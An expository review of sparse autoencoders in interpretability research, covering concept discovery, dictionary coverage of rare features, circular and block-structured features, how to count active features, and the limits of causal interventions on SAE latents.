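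Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most valuable for this kind of open-ended question. They distinguish discovering unknown concepts from acting on known ones, for which simpler methods have often worked better. In one evaluation they review, covering 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the activations themselves, even with scarce or mislabelled data. In another, prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model towards a chosen concept better than an SAE did. The classification result isn't surprising, since a reconstruction can't contain more information about an input than the original activation.

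Discovery is different because nobody can train a classifier for a concept they haven't thought of. In one study, researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that predicted a headline's popularity, and turned the descriptions of those latents into hypotheses. These hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from methods without an SAE. In another study, researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before a model began the second line of a rhyming couplet. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and interventions confirmed it.

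A concept can be useful even if the latent that revealed it detects it unreliably. Once an SAE has led people to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE. A latent that misses a third of these headlines would be a poor detector but could still lead them to the right hypothesis. For this purpose, a good L0 and dictionary size produce many candidates that testing confirms. The candidates also need to be specific, since a latent for all animals would not have revealed the plan to use "rabbit" as a rhyme.

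But a check can only reject bad candidates, not reveal a concept for which the dictionary has no latent, so discovery still benefits from completeness. The two successful examples also use different meanings of a true feature, since a hypothesis about headlines only has to be true of headlines, while the claim about rhyming has to be true of the network's computation. Peng and colleagues add that SAEs are improving at tasks with known concepts, so the division between the two uses may not last.

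### Whether the list of features ends

An SAE can catalogue every feature only if there are few enough for its dictionary to hold. To test how much their dictionaries covered, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase that named a concept and took the five most active latents. A language model described each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, covered only about 60 percent of them.

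Whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept depended closely on how often the concept's name appeared in the training data. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the frequency at which a dictionary became more likely than not to have a latent was slightly below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of latents that ever fire. In the largest dictionary, $N$ was about 12 million. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion latents that fire.

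Zipf's law, which Templeton and colleagues mention as a possible explanation, would produce this threshold. Under this law, the $n$-th most common item occurs with a frequency of roughly $c/n$ for some constant $c$. If a dictionary holds the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest has a frequency of roughly $c/N$, which matches the result if $c$ is a little below 1.

The list could be extremely long. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates - July 2024*, Chris Olah notes that the SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. With at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, there could be a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, or more. Olah compares the undiscovered features to dark matter, because they might make up most of the features but be too rare for any SAE to find. If an SAE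 needs 1,000 examples to learn a concept, one that appears once in a billion tokens requires a trillion tokens of training data.

A long tail affects dictionary size much more than L0. Each rare concept adds one latent to the dictionary but is almost never active. The average number of active concepts is the sum of their frequencies, so it depends on how quickly those frequencies fall:

| Frequency of the $n$-th concept | Effect of making a long list ten times longer |
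|---|---|
| proportional to $n^{-1.5}$ | almost no change in the number active |
| $1/n$ | adds 2.3 active concepts |
| proportional to $n^{-0.74}$ | multiplies the number active by about 1.8 |
| proportional to $n^{-0.57}$ | multiplies the number active by about 2.7 |

In the top row, the average number of active concepts is finite even if the list of concepts is endless. Michaud and colleagues measured the exponents in the bottom two rows from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. If features followed the same pattern indefinitely, the correct L0 would keep rising with the size of the dictionary. But the measurements describe only the latents of those two SAEs and may not apply to rare features that the SAEs missed.

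A model might know about a coffee shop without having a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can specify a concept by combining features for other concepts. In their example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York state would together identify New York City. Five features that are each present or absent have 32 combinations, enough for every London borough. Smith likewise objects that inferring a missing feature from a known fact assumes the strong hypothesis. So a model might have far fewer rare features than the long tail of facts it certainly knows.

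The frequency rule also doesn't show whether a missing feature is missing from the network or only from the SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to the model's training data, so a rare concept was rare for both. Training an SAE on extra text about the rarer boroughs would help separate the two explanations. Until then, the rule is most useful for planning. Someone who wants a latent for concepts that appear once in 10 million tokens can expect to need about 10 million live latents, but they still have to decide how rare a concept is worth finding.

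### Features with more than one dimension

The strong hypothesis also assumes that each feature is a single direction. A feature with several dimensions is interesting only if it can't be split into simpler features, so Engels and colleagues define when such a split is possible. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into parts $a$ and $b$ that satisfy either condition:

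$$\begin{aligned}
\text{independent parts:}\quad & p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b),\\
\text{mixture:}\quad & p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p'(a,b).
\end{aligned}$$

In a mixture, $b$ is zero on a share $w$ of the inputs, so those inputs occupy fewer dimensions than the rest. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while dog breeds might form a mixture because usually only one is present.

Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. Under any rotation of the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are never independent. The points don't form a mixture either, since a straight line meets the circle at no more than two points. Seven exact points for the days of the week are a less clear case. If the days are equally common, a line through two of the points contains 29 percent of the data, which makes the set a mixture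 under a literal reading of the definition. Engels and colleagues use graded versions of both conditions and concede that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective.

To find such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. All three ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. But they found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

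Larger models use the circles in their computations. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions about days correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. When they tried positions throughout the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

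Moving Mistral's layer 8 activation within a plane found from SAE latents also favored the new answer, by an average of 2.01 in the model's raw scores, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. Two layers earlier, the SAE plane gave an advantage of 2.32, while the directly fitted plane had almost no effect. The group of latents had therefore captured something more robust than a pattern in one layer, even though no single latent represented the circle.

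Olah argues that circular features are compatible with a version of the linear hypothesis in which features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. Each point on the circle gives a direction with a fixed meaning, but there are infinitely many of these directions and none is privileged. If meaning changed continuously around the circle, that would be a reason to treat the directions as one feature. For example, midnight on Tuesday might be represented between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found this kind of pattern in Mistral, where "very early" on a day lay closer to the previous day and "very late" closer to the next.

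### When a continuous feature becomes discrete

Whether a network represents a circle continuously may depend on how finely it has to distinguish points. Anthropic's 2023 toy model had many inputs arranged around a circle. For each example, the researchers chose an angle $\theta$ and a strength $m$, and the input at angle $\varphi$ had the value

$$x_\varphi = m\cos\left(\frac{\varphi-\theta}{\ell}\right) \quad\text{if } \frac{|\varphi-\theta|}{\ell}\le\frac{\pi}{2},$$

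and zero otherwise. The network had to compress these values and recover them. The length scale $\ell$ sets how wide an arc is active. At $\ell=1$ it is half the circle, and at $\ell=0.1$ it is only 18 degrees.

At $\ell=1$, the network needs only two numbers to recover the inputs exactly. If it stores $m\cos\theta$ and $m\sin\theta$, a weighted sum of them gives $m\cos(\varphi-\theta)$ for every $\varphi$, and setting negative values to zero gives the inputs. Shorter arcs require finer distinctions, which two numbers and this simple decoder can't provide. When the researchers varied the length scale, the continuous circle broke up into discrete units. They suggested that this "emergent discretization" might be what people mean by features, but warned that at the smallest scale it might be a failure of training.

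If they are right, discrete features could be real in some networks and absent in others that represent the same factor. The number of units would depend on the precision the network's task requires, so it would be a fact about the network, not about days or curves in general.

### Blocks of directions

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that SAEs preserve continuous shapes such as circles in their reconstructions but divide each shape among many latents. Each latent responds to a small region, so only the whole group conveys the geometry. Block-sparse featurizers, which Fel and colleagues developed in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single directions with blocks of several directions. They limit how many blocks are active but let the values inside an active block vary freely.

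Their justification begins with a generative model. Each activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional subspaces, plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If each block is active with probability $\pi$, and its values are spread evenly over a ball, the most probable code minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,(\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\ln\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\right),$$

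where $V$ is the volume of the ball. This is one of the few derivations that supplies a price for sparsity instead of leaving it to the trainer. Rarer features and noisier activations both raise the price. But someone still has to supply $\sigma^2$, $\pi$ and $V$, and activations have no obvious noise. The formula also changes with the unit of measurement. With blocks of three dimensions, using units a tenth as large multiplies $V$ by 1,000, although nothing about the network has changed. A full account would therefore need a stated precision, as description length does.

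On synthetic data made by summing circles, spheres and other shapes, individual blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of each shape's variance, compared with about 53 percent for a TopK SAE. This shows that blocks suit data made from low-dimensional shapes, but it does not show that real activations have this structure.

Description length gives more informative evidence. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Choosing 16 of 4,096 blocks takes about 148 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing those 48 directions individually from 12,288 takes about 449 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error but require more values, so the total description length eventually rises as blocks grow.

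On the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. With a tolerance of 20 percent of the variance, single directions took more bits at every dictionary size and sparsity shown, and results at 10 percent were similar. Even blocks with as many as 16 dimensions available used only about three on average. The agreement between the two measurements is encouraging, but both concern a vision model, and language models could differ. Fel and colleagues suggest that three dimensions might reflect the spatial nature of the vision model's tasks.

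### How to count active features

The circle shows how much the count depends on the unit. Suppose its points are evenly spread and each latent can take only positive values. The error is the share of squared length that the best reconstruction leaves out.

| Description of the circle | Size of dictionary | Active at once | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three latents, 120 degrees apart | 3 | 2 | 0 |
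| Seven latents, evenly spaced | 7 | 1 | 6.4% |
| Twelve latents, evenly spaced | 12 | 1 | 2.3% |
| One block of two directions | 1 block | 1 block, with 2 values | 0 |

If an activation contains 20 features of three dimensions each, it has 20 active blocks and 60 coordinates. An SAE might represent it with about 60 active latents, or with closer to 20 if its dictionary is wide enough to cover each feature finely. The correct L0 for single directions could therefore fall as the dictionary widens. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, however, the correct L0 rose from 7.6 to 11 when the dictionary grew from 25 to 50 latents, because the larger dictionary could represent more of the features. Both effects might occur at once in a real network.

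Counting blocks avoids this ambiguity only if the blocks are right. In the vision network InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found one block that covered curves of every orientation, where earlier work had found separate neurons and SAE latents for different angles. Orientation is a single angle, but 89 percent of the block's variance lay in three patterns that repeated once, twice and three times around the circle. Each pattern needs two dimensions, so the angle occupied at least six. A researcher could count one factor, three patterns or six coordinates. Smaller blocks might split the factor across several blocks, so the researcher would have to choose the block size as well as L0 and the number of blocks.

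### What interventions can single out

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) warns that researchers who make causal claims about SAE latents usually assume part of the answer about which features a network uses. When they change an activation and observe the output, they assume that the SAE has found the network's own directions, that these can't be broken down, that each has one meaning, and that none that matters is missing.

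Interventions do correct some mistakes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared latents chosen by when they fire with latents chosen by the effect of changing them, using four model-SAE pairs and eleven tasks. The two methods selected different latents, so a latent that is active whenever a model gives a certain answer may have little to do with producing it.

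Even a perfectly placed direction can fail a causal test. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent's decoder may match a true feature while its encoder never fires when the feature is present. The paper's test uses toy inputs that contain one known feature, switches off the matching latent, and calculates

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{\text{drop in the output for that feature}}{\text{average change in the outputs for all other features}}.$$

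A high value means the latent affects its own feature and little else, while a value near 1 means it has no special connection with the feature. The test is harder to apply to a language model because measuring side effects on other features requires a list of those features.

A deeper limitation is that an intervention changes an activation, not a decomposition. Adding a "blue square" direction has exactly the same effect as adding "blue" and "square" together if the two add up to the same vector. The network's output can't reveal which description the researcher had in mind. What an experiment can measure is whether the combination does more than its parts. If $F$ is the model's score for some answer, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two directions, the extra effect is

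$$\Delta = F(x+d_1+d_2)-F(x+d_1)-F(x+d_2)+F(x).$$

For small changes, $F$ is approximately linear and $\Delta$ is close to zero for every pair of directions, so methods that estimate effects from gradients can't distinguish a combination from its parts. Larger changes can reveal a difference, but most networks are nonlinear enough for $\Delta$ to differ from zero for many pairs. Researchers therefore have to decide how large an interaction must be for a combination to count as a separate feature.

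The weekday experiments have the same limitation. They show that Mistral uses the plane, but seven directions inside it could support the same interventions. Causal evidence can thus identify a subspace more convincingly than the units within it. Mistral has only seven answers to choose from, so its answer must change abruptly at some angles even if it represents time continuously. A task that required half-days would better test whether the intermediate positions matter.

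Another approach changes the network so that its features are known. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model around a fixed SAE, forcing the model's activations to be sparse combinations of the SAE's directions while largely preserving its performance. If the directions are kept distinct enough, each activation can be written as such a combination in only one way. The fine-tuned model then has a definite set of features, with a definite number active on each input. But both depend on the SAE the researchers chose, so we can't infer from them how many features the original model had.
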